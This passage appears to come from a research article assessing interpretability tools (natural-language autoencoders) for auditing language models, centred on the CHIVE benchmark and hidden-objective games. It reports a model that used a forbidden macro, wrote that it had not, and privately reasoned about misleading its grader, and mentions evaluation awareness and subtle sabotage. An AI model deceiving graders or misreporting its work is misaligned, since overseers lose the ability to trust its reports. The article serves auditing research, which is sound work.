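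Opus did use what the tools returned. In one case, a user pasted code recovered from a compiled program, and Gemma mistook an odd expression for a trick to stop the compiler from optimising it. The claim was that Gemma would make the same mistake without the surrounding code. The NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned compiler optimisation but never the surrounding code, which led Opus to the right answer.

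In another case, Gemma had to look up streamers' goals on the video site Twitch and chose a channel called "xqc" that the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated function in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Opus had got this case right when it saw only the conversation.

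When the NLA changed Opus's prediction, the change was usually towards "no effect". Accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on the false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on the true ones.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but not the connection between them. The NLA's output explicitly stated the causal link for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Examining every token, rather than only those Opus chose, raised the figure to just 1.2%. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but most of this information was already in the conversation, and adding the clues to the prediction changed the AUC by only 0.001.

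### Concepts that are out of place

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the contrast with earlier auditing games to how planted flaws appear in activations. A model with a secret word represents that word even when nobody has mentioned it, so an auditor can look for concepts that are active at the start of an answer but absent from the conversation. NLAs succeeded in a similar way in the hidden-objective game, by mentioning reward-model biases during a request for a recipe. In CHIVE, by contrast, the cause of a natural behaviour is something already in the prompt, such as the parameter names "max" and "min", so a tool that reports those names gives the auditor no new information.

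This account fits both sets of results, but the important difference may not be between planted and natural flaws. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, where nobody had planted it. In 10 of 16 tests, the NLA's output mentioned being tested in more than 5% of transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model itself never mentioned it. When the researchers rewrote test prompts to look more like real use, these mentions became less frequent or stayed the same. We can't check what the model recognised, but this is some evidence that activation-reading tools can detect a natural tendency when it involves a concept the model doesn't state.

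CHIVE could not include many such cases, because it covers only behaviours whose cause can be tested by editing the prompt. The researchers also dropped claims whose causes were vague or whose effects they couldn't reproduce. These restrictions make the test reliable but leave out many of the situations where an auditor would most need to look inside a model. The 30% minimum also excludes rare behaviour, such as the subtle sabotage that Petri found by searching thousands of conversations.

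Karvonen and colleagues allowed the predictors only to read activations, not to steer the model or edit prompts, because that would have amounted to running the experiment. In practice, an auditor with access to the model could make the edit and wouldn't need a prediction. The main results also come from two fairly small models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-8B. Most importantly, someone had found the behaviour before the tools were used, so the tools' failure doesn't show that they would be useless for finding it.

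### Learning from labelled natural behaviour

The same experiments can also be used as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, asking it whether each edit would change its answer. They tested it on two kinds of planted hint that weren't in its training data. Before training, the model answered yes to almost every question.

| Hint in the prompt | Real effects recognised | False alarms |
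|---|---|---|
| User's opinion about who is at fault in a dispute | 82% | 9% |
| Suggested answer to an exam question | 83% | 53% |

The training therefore carried over to a new setting, but unevenly. The trained model also improved on claims from Petri's simulated conversations. On new claims of the original kind, its AUC was within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's.

A Llama model trained on the same claims about Qwen predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well, so the improvement seems to come from learning how Qwen usually behaves, not from Qwen having special access to its own internal state. An auditor still has to supply the behaviour and the suspected cause, as with a targeted detector, so the trained model can't start an investigation by itself.

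### Tools for suggesting hypotheses

Supporters of these tools can reply that CHIVE tests them on the wrong task. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend NLAs mainly for suggesting hypotheses, which an auditor should then check by other means. They argue that auditors often start with only a vague idea of why a model did something, so it would be hard to know what to ask an activation oracle. An NLA doesn't take a question, and it can suggest something the auditor hadn't considered.

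They support this with case studies of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned that language long before the reply began, as if the model had already decided that the user really spoke Russian. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

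In another case, the correct answer to a sum was 491, but a deliberately faulty calculator returned 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer while reading the question and then relied on that answer. A separate analysis of the model's features supported this explanation.

The other two cases are weaker evidence that the NLA can be a source of new ideas. In one, the NLA's output included "rabbit" as a planned rhyme before the model had written the second line of a couplet, but earlier research had found such planning in Claude Haiku 3.5. In the other, the model kept answering 48 to a maths problem although its own working led to 24. The researchers suspected that the model had memorised a wrong answer in training before they used the NLA.

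Karvonen and colleagues tested whether these causes could be guessed without an NLA. They described each behaviour without its cause and asked two older Claude models for their five best explanations, ten times each. Both models' training data predate the NLA paper. The table shows how often the published cause was the first guess or among the first three.

| Behaviour | Opus 4.1: first guess | Opus 4.1: first three | Opus 4.5: first guess | Opus 4.5: first three |
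|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in another language | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ignoring the calculator | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Planning a rhyme | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Repeating a wrong answer | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In every case, the first three guesses included the published cause at least 60% of the time. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a frontier model could nearly always produce a roughly correct explanation within 10 to 100 guesses. If so, the harder part is choosing between explanations, which CHIVE tests.

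The comparison probably makes guessing look somewhat easier than it was. The people who wrote the descriptions left out the cause, but they knew it, and that could have influenced which details they included. The guessing models may also have known about rhyme planning from the earlier research. A list of guesses is useful only if the auditor can check them. An edit can test whether a parameter name matters, but confirming that someone mistranslated the training examples requires access to the training data. When such checks are slow, a tool that moves the right explanation up the list could save a lot of work.

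The four cases are also limited in what they can show about unseen flaws, because in each one someone had already noticed the odd behaviour and wanted to know its cause. Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools may be more useful earlier in an audit, for example to scan many transcripts for unusual tool outputs or to suggest what a planted flaw might be.

An example from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview shows what such a scan might find. The model had to write a script without macros, which are shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code. It used one anyway and added a line to the script stating that it hadn't. The NLA's descriptions included reasoning, which the model never wrote down, about how to mislead whoever was grading the work. Karvonen and colleagues think auditors already look for reasoning about graders, so they see a tool that reveals it as confirming a suspicion rather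 than creating one. But an auditor with the right general suspicion still has to find the transcripts where it applies. Nobody has yet measured how many natural flaws an NLA scan would find, or how many false leads an auditor would have to read through.
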